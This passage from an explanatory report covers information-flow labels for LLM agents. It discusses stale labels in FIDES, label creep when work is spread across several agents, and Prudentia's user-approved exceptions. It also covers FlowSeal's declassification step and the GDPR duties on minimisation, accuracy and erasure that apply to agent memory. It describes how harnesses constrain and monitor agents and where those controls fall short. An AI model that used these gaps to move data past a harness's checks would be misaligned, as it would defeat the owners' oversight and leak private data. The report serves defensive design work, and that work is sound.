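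Labels generally have the same limitation, because they record how secret or trustworthy data is, not whether it is still correct. They can also become outdated. In FIDES, tools attach labels when they read the data. If the owner later bars the accountant from seeing the price list, the label on the agent's copy will still list the accountant as a reader unless the harness updates it. A harness that looked up the current readers at each check would enforce the change for future messages.

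### Making labels less restrictive

Dividing the work among several agents can reduce label creep, because sensitive data then reaches fewer contexts. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied this in a simulation without language models. They generated tasks with 20 tool calls and spread the calls among agents. If a call returned sensitive data, the agent that made it received a high-sensitivity label, and so did every agent it passed its context to. The researchers counted the calls that introduced this label or ran under it, since a policy might block them.

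Direct links between agents helped because the data did not have to pass through other agents. With five agents and four sensitive calls, sending everything through a central coordinator raised the share of affected calls by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links. Using more agents lowered the share but added more links to monitor. Linking every pair takes 10 links for 5 agents and 190 for 20. Giving the sensitive calls to only a few agents also helped. No arrangement stopped the labels from spreading, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need a safe method of declassification.

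Another approach is to identify the messages that influenced an answer. In earlier work that Costa and colleagues describe, the software selects those messages and has the model answer again with only them in its context. The new answer then needs only those messages' labels, but the method requires extra model calls.

The user can also approve exceptions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, a system built on FIDES. Before reading a document, the agent can ask the user to vouch for it. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. Prudentia also gives the model information about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any human approval.

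For secrets, Kolluri and colleagues have the user approve each message separately instead of offering the same kind of general approval. They do this because whether the agent may share private information depends on the recipient and the situation. The shop's owner might let the agent publish the mug's retail price, for example, without wanting to allow every other message based on the price list.

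FlowSeal, described in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), uses labels to prevent privacy leaks. Ordinary code checks the recipient and content of each outgoing message. If the recipient's trustworthiness is unknown, the message goes through a separate declassification step before any sensitive record leaves. *APPA* (2026) keeps the labels strict and tries to help the agent recover after the harness blocks an action.

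### What data-protection law requires

When the data concerns people, reading less can also be a legal duty. Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose it is processed for. The duty falls on the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, such as the shop in the discount example. The shop would find it hard to justify giving an agent a customer's date of birth and 40 orders if a yes or no were enough.

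Zhang and colleagues based PrivacyPeek on this principle, but an unnecessary read in their benchmark isn't automatically illegal. They defined the minimum for invented tasks, whereas the GDPR's test depends on an organisation's actual purposes. In the United States, the HIPAA Privacy Rule has a similar "minimum necessary" standard for health information.

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. If a shop's agent sends a parcel to a customer's old address because it is still in the agent's memory, the shop may lose the parcel and also face a legal problem.

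Article 17 gives people the right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" in certain situations, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose, or when the person withdraws consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for keeping the data. There are exceptions, such as records the law requires the organisation to keep. A shop may therefore have to delete a customer's birthday but keep their invoices for the tax authorities.

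The right to erasure covers any personal data in an agent's transcripts, summaries and memory entries, as well as in the original database, so the shop has to be able to find it there. When the shop erases data, Article 19 requires it to tell everyone to whom it has disclosed that data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The shop may therefore need a record of where its agent has sent customers' data.

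These rules do not protect the supplier's price for the mug, because a company's price is not normally personal data. The owner would have to rely on contracts and the harness to protect it. The discount tool's answer is personal data if the transcript connects it to a particular customer. If that customer has a right to erasure, the shop may have to delete even the "yes", but it won't have to search the agent's notes for an address or a list of purchases that the agent never received.
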